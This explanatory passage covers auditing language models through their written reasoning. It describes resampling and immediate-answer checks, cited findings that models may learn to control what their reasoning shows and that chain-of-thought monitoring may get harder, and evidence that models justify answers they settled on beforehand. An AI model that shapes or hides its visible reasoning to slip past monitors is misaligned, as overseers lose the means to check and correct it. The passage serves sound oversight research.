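If a model could have answered without writing out a solution, resampling any one sentence of the solution will hardly change its answers, and every step will look unimportant. An auditor who sees this pattern can check by asking the model for an immediate answer 100 times. If 95 are correct, the model didn't need the written solution, and a reader can't assume that the solution explains how it got the answer. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model might still do part of the work internally while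 it writes.

Monitoring language models through their written reasoning will probably become harder as the models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when they are better at basic text prediction or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, but it also expects monitoring to become harder.

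A model can also settle on an answer before it writes the steps that appear to lead to it. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether prompts included the final answer and found that this affected performance more than the wording of the reasoning did. It concluded that models may often justify an answer they already have. The experiments mainly used one set of text problems and supplied answers that a user normally wouldn't, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

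An auditor can use an agent's written plan to predict what it will do next, and can test whether changing the plan changes the action. The commands, tool outputs and changed files are better evidence of what the agent did than its own account.
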